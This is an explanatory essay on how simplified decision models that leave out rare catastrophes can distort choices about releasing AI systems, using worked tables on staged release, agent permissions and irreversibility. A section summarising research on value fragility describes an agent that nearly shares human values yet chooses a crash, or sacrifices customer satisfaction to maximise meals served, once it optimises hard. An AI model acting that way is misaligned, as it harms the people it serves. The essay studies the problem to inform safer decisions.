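# Coarse-grained decision models that omit catastrophic outcomes when evaluating AI deployment

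## What is a coarse-grained decision model, and how does it lose the catastrophes?

A coarse-grained decision model, or coarse model, is a simplified description of a choice. It lists a few broad outcomes in place of the many that could occur, with a value and a probability for each. People rely on such models whenever they weigh the pros and cons of a plan. In artificial intelligence (AI), the plan is often to release a new system, and the list might consist of more revenue, some wrong answers, some misuse and some bad press. It tends to leave out rare and very large harms. This omission sometimes reverses the choice. To find out whether it does, one has to compare the coarse model with a detailed model, which is the fuller description, real or ideal, that someone with more time and knowledge would have written.

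### Options, states and outcomes

Decision theory is the study of how choices ought to fit with beliefs and values. It describes a choice in terms of options, which are the things a person can do, and states of the world, which are conditions outside the person's control that affect how each option turns out. An option and a state together produce an outcome. Each state has a probability, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is by the person's own values.

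In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma considers whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. She supposes a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy.

| | Boat seaworthy (50%) | Boat not seaworthy (50%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on a boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay in home town | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column gives the expected utility of each option, which is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For the boat, this is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. The orthodox rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which here is the boat. The decision margin is the difference in expected utility between the best option and the next best, which here is 10.

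Multiplying utilities by probabilities makes sense only if the sizes of the differences between utilities are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holiday destinations to illustrate the usual way of setting those differences. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility for that person is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

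Thoma calls her table "hopelessly underspecified". She would also care about having enough money for the year, and a year afloat with no storm damage is worth much less to someone who is broke. Strictly, an outcome needs more detail whenever some further circumstance would change how much the chooser wants it, so anyone who followed this rule exactly would never finish the table. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "I drink lemonade this weekend" is not specific enough to count as an outcome, because lemonade is better in hot weather than in cold.

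### Small worlds and the grand world

The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954) that a person has, in principle, only one decision to make, which is how to live. The person would choose a single policy for every contingency, taking into account all the ways the world might be. Savage called this all-inclusive setting the grand world.

Savage thought "Look before you leap" was the right principle to study, but "utterly ridiculous" at its logical extreme, because people cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. His practical advice also draws on the opposing proverb, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". A person should limit a decision to a small world, narrow enough to examine completely before acting, and leave the rest for later. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the two proverbs to define a world as small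 if it is always feasible to look before leaping, and large if it contains bridges that nobody can cross in advance.

Savage used a dozen eggs to illustrate how a small world is derived from a larger one. Each egg may be good or rotten, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg needs just two states. The small-world state "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 states of the larger world. The small world still covers every possibility, but it doesn't distinguish between the states it groups together. Savage distinguished this from ignoring some states outright, which he thought might be useful when a person regards them as "virtually impossible". Both operations shorten the decision table, but they lose catastrophes in different ways.

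When a model's states are coarse, its outcomes are too. Savage imagined a man named Jones who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The simple analysis treats each option as a sure enjoyment. But the convertible is worth its fragility only if Jones gets his long vacation somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if illness in the family causes a financial emergency. Each seemingly definite outcome in the small world is therefore a gamble in the grand one. Likewise, the outcome "successful release" in a table about an AI system covers many later events, some of which may be terrible.

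An analyst with finite time may be right to leave some possibilities out of a model. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models a decision-maker with a limited number of memory states and calls a world small or big according to its complexity relative to that capacity. Ignoring some possibilities altogether and concentrating on the rest can be the best way to learn in a big world, but never in a small one. Savage offered no rule for deciding what to leave out. He thought that choosing a small world, in his sense, was a matter of judgment and experience. He believed the risk of being taken in by a bad one was remote, but he had no practical test for it and conceded that this was "ground for caution".

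Savage and *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) disagree about whether adding detail to a model can change a decision. According to *Defeasible Decisions*, Savage thought it cannot, because the values a person assigns already reflect whatever that person has not made explicit. *Defeasible Decisions* holds that such changes are "a fact of life" and that the remedy is to keep enlarging the model over time. Savage's position is plausible for an ideal reasoner whose rough figure for "successful release" already accounts for everything that could follow. It is much less plausible for a committee that estimated the figure quickly, since the figure probably leaves out any catastrophe that nobody on the committee considered.

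### Thin tails and fat tails

The tail is the rare, extreme end of the range of outcomes, which here means very large, improbable losses. The error from leaving it out depends on how quickly probabilities fall as losses grow. In a thin tail they fall so fast that extreme losses add little to the average loss, while in a fat tail they fall slowly enough that extreme losses can make up most of it.

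*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) uses weight and wealth to explain the difference between thin-tailed and fat-tailed harms. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so adding one person to a crowd hardly changes its average weight, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people together. Heart attacks have a thin tail. The year's total comes from many separate events, and it is practically impossible for a single day to account for 99% of it. When the tail is fat, most of the harm comes from the largest single event.

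A passing remark by Savage shows how natural it is to assume thin tails. Statisticians often suppose that the penalty for a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error. Savage admitted that this is unreasonable for enormous errors, but he said such errors are so improbable that misjudging their penalty matters very little compared with the simplicity gained. This is good advice when probabilities shrink much faster than losses grow, but it can fail badly otherwise.

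### How the tail drops out

A coarse-grained model can lose the catastrophic tail by cutting it off, averaging it with milder outcomes or never listing it. Each mistake has its own remedy, although one decision table can contain all three.

An analyst who uses a cut-off treats any event below a certain probability as if it could not happen. The cut-off can be explicit, but it can also enter implicitly through the data, as in the flood defence example in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). An engineer who plans levees from the historical record alone will give zero or near-zero probability to any flood worse than the worst on record, even though that record flood was itself worse than any recorded before it.

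Pre-release tests of AI systems can hide a similar probability floor. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a language model may give only safe responses in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it is processing billions of requests. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100 million, independently of the others, draws out instructions for making a chemical weapon. A beta test of 100,000 requests then has about a 99.9% chance of finding no such failure. An analyst who ignores anything rarer than one in a million per request will also leave the failure out of the model. That floor looks cautious for a single request, but the deployment decision covers a billion requests, over which the failure should happen about ten times.

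A coarse-grained model can include a catastrophe in a broader category but give that category the wrong value. Suppose a release plan has a single row for "misuse" and, again with made-up numbers, 999 out of every thousand misuse incidents cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion. The true average is about $11 million per incident, but a team that pictures a typical case will write down $1 million, which leaves out the effect of the worst incident. Grouping the incidents would be harmless if the team valued the row at $11 million, because that average accounts for all of them.

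Using past data instead of a mental picture may not help much. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* reports that 92% of observations fall below the true mean in one common fat-tailed distribution, the one behind the saying that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth. A company that averages its own short list of past incidents will therefore usually get too low a figure, because the incident that would raise the average has not happened yet.

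Finally, a model can omit an outcome because nobody thought of it. In *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, Drechsler (2012) calls this state space uncertainty, meaning that the list of states is not exhaustive, so something unforeseen can occur. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson call it limited awareness. By their definition, a person is aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. She can therefore be unaware of a possibility because it is beyond the science of her day, as a global greenhouse effect was for the early industrialists, or simply because she is absent-minded.

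Their main example is a conservationist who is thinking of releasing a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Her table has two states: the moth eats the cactus, or it does not. It has no column for the moth becoming a pest and eating native plants. When Australia tried this in the 1920s, the moth did destroy the cactus, but some other imported species turned out badly. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assessing a new model only as a chat assistant, with columns for wrong answers and offensive ones. If thousands of businesses then connect the model to their payment systems, one shared fault could halt them all on the same day. The developer would have left this outcome out without ever judging how likely it was. A table can also omit options. A developer who has never heard of releasing a system in stages will not consider doing so.

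Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways for a table to grow, refinement and expansion, which helps show why the remedies differ. Someone deciding whether to rent or buy a home might refine her table by splitting existing columns according to whether interest rates rise. She might also realise that her landlord could sell the apartment, which was in none of her columns, and expand the table to include it. A badly averaged category needs refinement. Outcomes removed by a cut-off need expansion, which is easy because the analyst already knows what to put back, but an analyst who was never aware of an outcome doesn't know what to add. She could add a catch-all column headed "none of the above", though it is hard to say what value belongs in it. Steele and Stefánsson reject the catch-all as a general model of limited awareness, but they argue that people can anticipate becoming aware of more,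 and can plan for it, without knowing what the new possibilities will be.

### The running example

Suppose a company has finished a new AI system and can release it in one of two ways. Full release makes the system available to everyone at once. Staged release starts with a limited group of users or limited permissions and extends access as evidence comes in. The figures below are invented for illustration. They give each option's result relative to staged release, so the figures for staged release are all zero.

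| | Extra earnings | Expected cost of extra ordinary incidents | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | $200 million | $20 million | +$180 million |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release earns more because more customers pay sooner. It also brings more ordinary incidents, such as outages, small frauds and leaks of personal data. Their cost is an expected cost, so a 20% chance of $100 million in damage would count as $20 million. On these numbers, full release scores higher in the coarse model, with a decision margin of $180 million.

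The example uses dollars where the theory calls for utilities. The usual justification, which Savage traces to Daniel Bernoulli, is that money can stand in for utility as long as none of the gambles would greatly change the chooser's wealth. A loss of many billions would break that condition for a single company. The example therefore counts gains and losses to everyone, because a sum that would ruin most firms is still small compared with the wealth of a large economy.

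The table leaves out one outcome, a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion and may be more likely under full release than under staged release.

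## When does a coarse model give the same recommendation as a detailed one?

A coarse model and a detailed model can assign each option values that differ by billions of dollars and still rank the options in the same order, because a ranking depends only on the differences in value between options. For the release decision, the probability of the omitted $100 billion catastrophe therefore matters less than how much that probability differs between full release and staged release.

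### The condition for an unchanged ranking

Let V(a) stand for the true value of an option a, meaning its expected utility in the detailed model. Let M(a) stand for its value in the coarse model, and T(a) for the expected contribution of everything that the coarse model omits or values wrongly. Then

V(a) = M(a) + T(a)

If the coarse model leaves out only harms, T(a) is negative. The same equation holds for a second option b, and subtracting one from the other shows that a is better than b exactly when

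M(a) − M(b) > T(b) − T(a)

The left side is a's lead over b in the coarse model. The right side is the harm the model omits for a minus the harm it omits for b. If the lead is larger than this difference, a really is better.

In the running example, each 0.1 percentage point of probability adds $100 million to an option's expected cost. The table below shows two cases, with amounts in millions of dollars.

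| Chance of catastrophe (full / staged) | Full release, M + T = V | Staged release, M + T = V | True lead of full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% / 0.5% | 180 − 500 = −320 | 0 − 500 = −500 | +180 |
| 0.5% / 0.1% | 180 − 500 = −320 | 0 − 100 = −100 | −220 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% under both full and staged release, the expected losses from catastrophe cancel out and full release stays ahead by $180 million, as in the coarse model. If staging cuts the chance to 0.1%, full release is $220 million worse. The two options break even when staging cuts the chance by 0.18 percentage points.

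Only the value of staged release differs between the two cases. A company that correctly estimated the risk of full release at 0.5% would still need to know how much of that risk staging would remove before it could choose between the two options.

The cancellation in the top row applies only to the two options listed. Suppose the company could also delay the release for a year and fix the fault behind the catastrophe. Delaying would then avoid the $500 million expected loss that comes with either kind of release, but a model that omits the catastrophe would also omit this benefit.

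An analyst who cannot estimate T may still be able to limit how much it varies. Suppose T never differs between any two options by more than some amount e. Let a be the best option in the coarse model and b the best in truth. The cost of choosing a is

V(b) − V(a) = [M(b) − M(a)] + [T(b) − T(a)]

The first bracket is zero or negative, because a has the highest coarse value. The second is at most e, so the coarse choice costs at most e, however large the omitted harms are in total. The decision margin lowers this limit to e minus the margin, so if the margin exceeds e, the coarse choice is certainly right. In the case with chances of 0.5% and 0.1%, e is $400 million and the margin is $180 million, so the largest possible loss is $220 million, which is exactly what full release costs.

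The limit's usefulness depends on the decision. If the company is choosing between two price plans for a system that the same customers will use in the same way, the chance of catastrophe can hardly differ between the plans, so e is small. A choice about how many people get the system and what permissions they have changes who could cause a disaster with it, so e may be larger. A larger worst-case loss also increases e. If the catastrophe could cost $1 trillion, the same gap of 0.4 percentage points would make e $4 billion.

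### Grouping outcomes

Coarseness by itself does not create any T. Suppose a group of outcomes has probabilities p₁, p₂, … and utilities u₁, u₂, …, so that together they contribute p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … to an option's expected utility. Replacing them with a single outcome, whose probability is the sum of theirs and whose utility is their probability-weighted average, leaves that contribution unchanged. Decision theorists call this property partition invariance, where a partition is a division of the possibilities into groups that do not overlap and together cover every possibility.

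A correct model can have just one outcome, "whatever happens". In the running example with chances of 0.5% and 0.1%, an analyst could replace all the columns with a single number for each option, −$320 million for full release and −$100 million for staged release. The model would still recommend staged release by the right margin. Partition invariance guarantees that a correct coarse model exists, but it doesn't supply the figures, and the analyst had to consider the catastrophe to find these two.

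The philosopher James Joyce thinks that any reasonable theory of choice must have this property. Only a partition-invariant theory, Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues, can apply to the small-world decisions that people actually face. Savage's own formula lacks it, and is sure to give the right answer only if the act and the state together settle everything the person cares about. Joyce prefers a formula from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which works for any grouping E₁, E₂ and so on:

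value of A = P(E₁ given A) × value of (A and E₁) + P(E₂ given A) × value of (A and E₂) + …

Each value in this formula depends on both the group and the option. The "serious incident" column may therefore need one figure for staged release, which involves a few thousand testers, and a much larger one for full release, where the same fault could reach hospitals and banks. A team that uses one average severity for the whole column violates the proviso, even if that average is accurate for one of the options.

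Joyce adds a refinement from causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they would bring about. The probabilities used to average a group should be the ones that would hold if the person carried out the act. Past records can give the wrong probabilities. Suppose developers stage the release of their most dangerous systems and release the harmless ones to everyone at once. Serious incidents will then be worse on average among staged releases, although staging did not make them worse. An analyst who copied those averages into the table would penalise staged release for the danger that led developers to choose it.

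In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) state the proviso that the utility of each coarse outcome must equal the weighted average of the utilities of the detailed outcomes inside it. Violating this proviso can reverse the recommendation in the running example even if no row is missing. Suppose the $20 million cost of ordinary incidents came from multiplying 20 extra incidents by a typical cost of $1 million. If the true average is about $11 million, as in the earlier misuse example, their expected cost is about $220 million. Full release then loses about $20 million instead of gaining $180 million.

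### Two outcomes in place of many

A policy model of AI competition contains an explicit defence of extreme coarseness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, study a proposed technology for AI chips. A processor attached to each chip would let its owner prove to others how the chip is being used. They ask whether two rival blocs would keep an agreement built on it. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. A bloc that cheats starts a race, which ends in a catastrophe worth 0 with probability P(doom). Otherwise one bloc wins, and winning is worth U(W). If P(W | D) is the cheater's chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, the agreement is stable when

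U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%, cheating pays only for a bloc with at least a 74% chance of winning.

Real races could end in many ways between a very good outcome and a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie reply that for any richer set of outcomes, some single probability of a very good or catastrophically bad outcome leads to equivalent conclusions. This is mathematically correct, because any average utility between those of the best and worst outcomes equals the average utility of some gamble on just those two. The holiday lottery used the same method to set Bangkok's utility between Amsterdam's and Cardiff's.

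However, the matching probability is calculated from the richer model and need not be the real chance of any event. Full release in the running example has an expected value of −$320 million. A two-outcome model could describe it as a gamble between earning $200 million with no harm and earning the same sum but suffering the $100 billion catastrophe. The matching probability of catastrophe is 0.52%. The real chance is 0.5%, and the other 0.02 percentage points account for $20 million in expected losses from ordinary incidents. Someone who put an expert's estimate of 0.5% into the two-outcome model would slightly underestimate the expected loss. The error could be much larger if the richer model contained many bad outcomes short of the worst one.

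Aarne and Petrie concede a related weakness in their own model, which assigns a value of zero to both losing the race and catastrophe. They call this unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and they accept that a more realistic value could make cheating more tempting. For example, suppose U(W) is still 1.5, P(doom) is still 10%, and the cheater has a 70% chance of winning. If losing is worth 0, cheating is worth 0.945 and the agreement holds. If losing is worth 0.3, cheating is worth 0.9 × (0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 1.026 and the agreement fails, even though the model distinguishes no more outcomes than before.

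### Leaving whole subjects out

Grouping applies to possibilities that the analyst knows about and could average. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, the economists Grant and Quiggin (2008) consider a harder case, in which a person is unaware of some possibilities. They ask when that person's best choice would still be part of the best plan for someone aware of every possibility.

Grant and Quiggin describe the world as a long list of statements that are each true or false. Nature determines some of them, such as whether a hurricane strikes Galveston, and a person decides others, such as whether she insures her house in Houston. She considers only some of the statements of each kind. Grant and Quiggin show that two conditions are enough to make her choice right.

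The condition on her values is multiplicatively separable utility. Let x be the utility she gets from the matters she considers and y the utility from the matters she does not. Her total utility u must have the form

u = x + y + kxy

where k is a constant and both 1 + kx and 1 + ky are always positive. If k is zero, the two parts simply add up. If k is negative, a gain in one part of her life is worth less to her when the other part is going well. The condition on her beliefs is independence: the events she considers must be statistically independent of the events she does not.

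When k is zero, the proof takes one line. Expected total utility is expected x plus expected y, her considered choice affects only x, and so the choice with the highest expected x is the best one overall. Independence is not even necessary. When k is not zero, the formula can be rewritten as

1 + ku = (1 + kx)(1 + ky)

Because the two factors are independent, the average of this product equals the product of their averages. The average of 1 + ky is positive and the same whichever option she chooses, so multiplying by it doesn't change how the options rank.

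In Grant and Quiggin's example, k is −1 for a person whose gains in money add up and whose willingness to accept a given gamble does not depend on her wealth. An inheritance she never thought about makes no difference to whether she should insure her house, provided the inheritance is unrelated to the weather. Without such independence, she can misjudge the insurance. For example, if a flood that ruined her house would also close her employer, and she considers only the house, she will undervalue the insurance because she has not noticed that it pays out just when she loses her salary.

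The formal set-up also requires that the utility y depend only on events and choices she has not considered, so her current choice has no effect on it. This requirement is easy to miss because it is part of the notation and not one of the two named conditions. In the notation used earlier, with k at zero, T is the same for every option and e is zero, so the coarse choice is right.

Release decisions often violate this requirement. A developer may never have considered that someone could use its system to shut down a power grid, but the choice between full and staged release still affects whether that person gets access. This is true even if the developer's beliefs about the two factors are independent. The number of people who want to attack a power grid may be unrelated to the number of customers who will pay for the product, but full release still gives the attackers access. The requirement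 is more plausible for a disaster with an unrelated cause, such as an earthquake that would strike the company's headquarters under either plan.

Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent". They conclude that when the conditions hold, telling a decision-maker about possibilities she overlooked only gives her more to calculate. Even as she became aware of more possibilities over the years, she would never have reason to think that an earlier decision had been a mistake given what she knew had happened at the time. When the conditions fail, outside intervention may improve her decision. They also hold that she cannot be certain that she is unaware of something, but that past surprises can justify believing it. She might then add a rule of thumb to her calculations. Their main example is the precautionary principle, that people should avoid some risks of serious harm even before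 the evidence is complete.

### When the chooser gives bad outcomes extra weight

The argument so far relies on averages, and some philosophers deny that a rational person must choose by averages. Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows people to give more weight to worse outcomes. For someone who cares about the spread of outcomes in this way, a coarse model that replaces a group of outcomes with its average may give a different recommendation from a detailed one.

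An option's risk-weighted value starts with the utility of its worst outcome, which is the least the person can get. Each step up to the next better outcome adds the gain in utility, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability p of doing at least that well. If the weight is p itself, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where the function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. Her usual example of a cautious attitude is r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance of an improvement a weight of only 25%.

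Thoma and Weisberg show the effect of grouping with a gamble that yields a utility of 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/3. The chance of getting at least 1 is 2/3 and the chance of getting 2 is 1/3. With r(p) = p², the value is

0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9

Now combine the outcomes 0 and 1 into one. Taken alone, an even chance of 0 or 1 has a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² = 1/4. The coarser gamble therefore yields 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, and its value is

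1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 4/9

Grouping has changed the answer, although the person's beliefs and values are the same. It could also change a choice, because a guaranteed utility of 1/2 is worse than the detailed gamble and better than the coarse one. Ordinary expected utility is 1 for both versions, as partition invariance requires.

Buchak accepts that her theory lacks partition invariance but thinks critics overstate the damage. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she responds to Rachael Briggs's objection that followers of the theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Briggs imagined buying a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Buchak points out that grouping still works for what she calls contiguous sets, which have no outside outcome ranked between their members. Every cursed yogurt in the example is worse than every uncursed one,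 so the buyer can assess the cursed cases together. The buyer cannot do this for the cases with a topping, because they include some of the best outcomes and some of the worst.

In the three-outcome gamble, for example, the outcomes 0 and 1 are next to each other in the ranking, and the coarse gamble is worth 5/9 again if the combined outcome has a utility of 3/8 instead of 1/4. That utility stays correct even if the top prize rises from 2 to 3, but it depends on the probability of winning the top prize, so nobody can calculate it from the group alone. Buchak grants that with more than two groups, the value of each can depend on the probabilities of the others, and that people who follow her theory have more trouble simplifying than people who maximise expected utility. She suggests that this may just make them "appropriately discriminating".

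For an AI release, a row that groups all the worst disasters would be contiguous. A "misuse" row that runs from petty fraud to a $10 billion attack would not be contiguous if a $50 million outage had its own row, because the outage falls between them in severity. A committee that wanted to weight risks as Buchak allows would have to group outcomes by severity, but most lists of AI harms group them by cause.

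### The Allais paradox with the rest of life included

The loss of partition invariance also threatens the main evidence for the risk-weighted theory, a set of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer gamble A to gamble B in the table below, and many of them also prefer C to D. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both preferences consistent with expected utility. The risk-weighted theory fits both if winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p².

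| Gamble | Value if the prizes are final | Value with later uncertainty included |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
| B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| D: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

The middle column treats a million dollars as a final outcome. Thoma and Weisberg object that this is unjustified in a theory without partition invariance, since a millionaire can still fall ill or lose everything in a lawsuit. They replaced each prize with a bell curve centred on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to represent how the rest of life might turn out. In the right-hand column, which shows the results, B beats A, so the theory no longer fits the preferences it was meant to explain. Gamble A had seemed attractive because it was safe, but in the detailed model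 its prize is uncertain too.

They then searched for a version that would restore the usual pattern, using functions of the form r(p) = pˣ. With a standard deviation of 0.2, no value of x they tried between 1 and 10 worked. With a standard deviation of 0.1, values from 2.05 to almost 2.9 worked, but a spread that narrow implies near-certainty that life with the million will go better than the life the person expected without it. The values that worked also imply extreme risk aversion, since even with x at 2, a person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

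Buchak (2017) offers two defences in *Replies to Commentators*. One is that the bell curves have the wrong shape. A million dollars makes the worst outcomes much less likely, so its curve should have a long tail only on the left, while the curve for winning nothing should have one on the right. With these curves and the utility of $5 million lowered to 1.3, the usual preferences return at spread settings up to 0.17. But for curves this lopsided, a setting of 0.17 gives a standard deviation of about 0.106, hardly more than the 0.1 that had seemed too small. The model still implies a chance of only about one in three million that the winner's life will go no better than the average life without the money.

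The other defence is that people who answer Allais's question should take the prizes at face value, and that the theory captures how they reason about that idealised choice. If their real choices are more complicated, they are misapplying good reasoning when they use it there. This defence may well save the theory as an account of what is rational in principle, but it doesn't support a committee that wants to apply risk weights to a short table about an AI release, because the uncertainty missing from such a table is real.

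Thoma and Weisberg conclude that a coarse model evaluated by expected utility will usually be closer to the detailed risk-weighted answer than a coarse model with risk weights. Even a supporter of the risk-weighted theory could accept this. The coarse expected-utility model matches the detailed one, and Buchak herself notes that, under plausible assumptions, her risk-weighted theory and expected utility theory favour almost the same choices in the grand world.

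This conclusion is somewhat less secure when losses are very large. Suppose the catastrophe in the running example has a 0.25% chance under full release and a 0.1% chance under staged release. By expected utility, full release wins by $30 million. With r(p) = p², a small chance of the worst outcome gets nearly twice as much weight, and staged release wins by about $119 million. The disagreement mostly disappears once the model includes other risks to the world economy, because ordinary economic swings are far larger than the $100 billion loss, so the loss no longer separates the worst cases from the rest. A catastrophe larger than all those swings would remain among the worst cases however much detail the analyst added, and a cautious chooser would still give it extra weight.

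Small worlds are not a problem only for probability-based theories. Some critics of those theories favour conviction narrative theory, which holds that people facing deep uncertainty choose using stories that feel convincing. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, accuses these critics of a double standard for faulting the probabilistic approach when it fails on grand-world problems while praising their own for how it handles small-world ones. A board that replaced its decision table with a persuasive story about the launch could leave out the same $100 billion catastrophe.

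## How does an omitted catastrophe distort the choice?

Omitting a catastrophe reverses the choice between two options when the expected loss from the catastrophe is greater for the higher-scoring option, by more than that option's lead in the model. This can happen systematically, because the features that make an option score well in a coarse model, such as reaching more users or starting sooner, often also raise the risk of the omitted catastrophe.

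### Choosing the highest score

A company might be deciding how many permissions to give an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. Each permission lets the agent take one more kind of action, such as sending email or making payments. The company can grant x permissions, from 0 to 10. The measured benefit is 10x, and the expected loss from rare disasters, which the coarse model omits, is x². The loss grows faster than x because permissions can be more dangerous together. An agent that can both read bank details and send payments is more dangerous than two agents with one of those powers each.

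| Permissions (x) | Measured benefit (10x) | Omitted loss (x²) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The coarse model scores 10 permissions highest, but the omitted loss reduces their value to zero. The best choice is 5, worth 25. Each extra permission adds 10 to the score, while the omitted loss rises at a rate of 2x, where x is the number of permissions, so every addition beyond 5 does more harm than good. If a rule had capped permissions at 5, the same coarse model would have led to the right answer. The extra options made the choice worse because the highest score was where the omitted loss was greatest. In some economic growth models, too, the AI progress that raises output also raises the danger.

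A milder version of this problem arises even when a model's errors are random. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average, because the option they pick tends to be one whose estimate was too high. In their simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. The disappointment grows to about two standard deviations with 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

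Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment, though less than the original paper reported. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* that paper, traced the original figure of 0.22 to an error in their simulation.

The optimizer's curse doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. If the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though the chooser expects too much from it. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior view of what such options are usually worth, and giving noisier estimates less weight. This can change the ranking. Suppose a company's projects are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation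 of 10. Project A has an estimated value of 20, with a standard error of 20, and project B has an estimated value of 12, with a standard error of 5. The adjusted estimates are 4 for A and 9.6 for B.

Discounting the measured benefits helps less when the model omits a catastrophe. If an analyst halves all the benefits, she replaces 10x with 5x, where x is the number of permissions, and still gives the agent ten permissions. To choose fewer, she has to suspect that the error grows with x.

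Selection is most dangerous when the search is very powerful. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who train an agent until its values closely match human values and then let it optimise the world with ever greater power. They call the agent's values catastrophic if, in the limit of increasing power, the expected outcome is the worst possible for humans.

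In a railway example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two switches with four possible settings. Humans value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.0 will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that one misjudged state is enough to cause such a choice in any finite world where humans rate no state as perfect and don't value all states equally. In a continuous world, catastrophic values can pass the researchers' test however strict it is, as long as it allows some disagreement. The proof adds a narrow spike to the agent's values at the state that humans like least.

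A third result covers agents that care about everything humans care about but weigh those things differently. A restaurant agent that values the number of meals served and customer satisfaction might still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Agents like this can choose an outcome humans dislike whenever there is one that cannot be improved in one respect without a loss in another.

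Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values can pass the test, but say they have not shown how likely training is to produce them. They describe the spike as "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to be well aligned with humanity. To put a probability on catastrophe, they would need an assumption about how likely training is to produce each possible set of values, which their model does not include.

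Their proofs are a reason to worry about how many options are searched using a decision model. A model that is accurate for nearly every option can still be badly wrong about the one with the highest score. A board that compares two release plans does little searching, but a program that tries thousands of configurations will find a badly misjudged option like this if there is one. Cross and colleagues suggest designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options. In the permissions example, a random choice among the five highest-scoring whole numbers, 6 to 10, is worth 14 on average, while the highest-scoring number is worth 0.

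### Releases that nobody can undo

Timing matters when a release could do permanent damage. Suppose a system would earn 60 in each of two periods but has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would cause a loss of 10,000 after release. If the company waits one period, research will reveal whether the fault exists.

| What the model includes | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings only | 120 | 60 |
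| Earnings and catastrophe | 120 − 100 = 20 | 0 |
| Earnings, catastrophe and learning | 20 | 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 |

The coarse model in the top row favours immediate release by 60, although waiting is really better by 39.4. The middle row shows that adding the catastrophe alone does not fix the mistake. An analyst who subtracts the expected loss of 100 but assumes that the company will learn nothing would value a later release at 60 − 100 = −40. She would value waiting at 0, because she would never release afterwards, and would still prefer to release now. Waiting is worth 59.4 only because the company can cancel the release if research finds the fault.

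Economists call the amount missing from the middle row option value, or quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by Claude Henry from the same year developed the idea for environmental decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) calculates it as the value of waiting for someone who will use the new information, minus the value for someone who plans without it, which in the example is 59.4 − 0 = 59.4. The paper describes it as a kind of tax on the immediate option, so that an analyst who ignores future information still makes the right choice.

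Option value can never be negative, because a person who receives information is free to ignore it. Mathematically, the average of the best results in each case is at least as high as the best average result from a single fixed plan:

E[max(release, cancel)] ≥ max(E[release], E[cancel])

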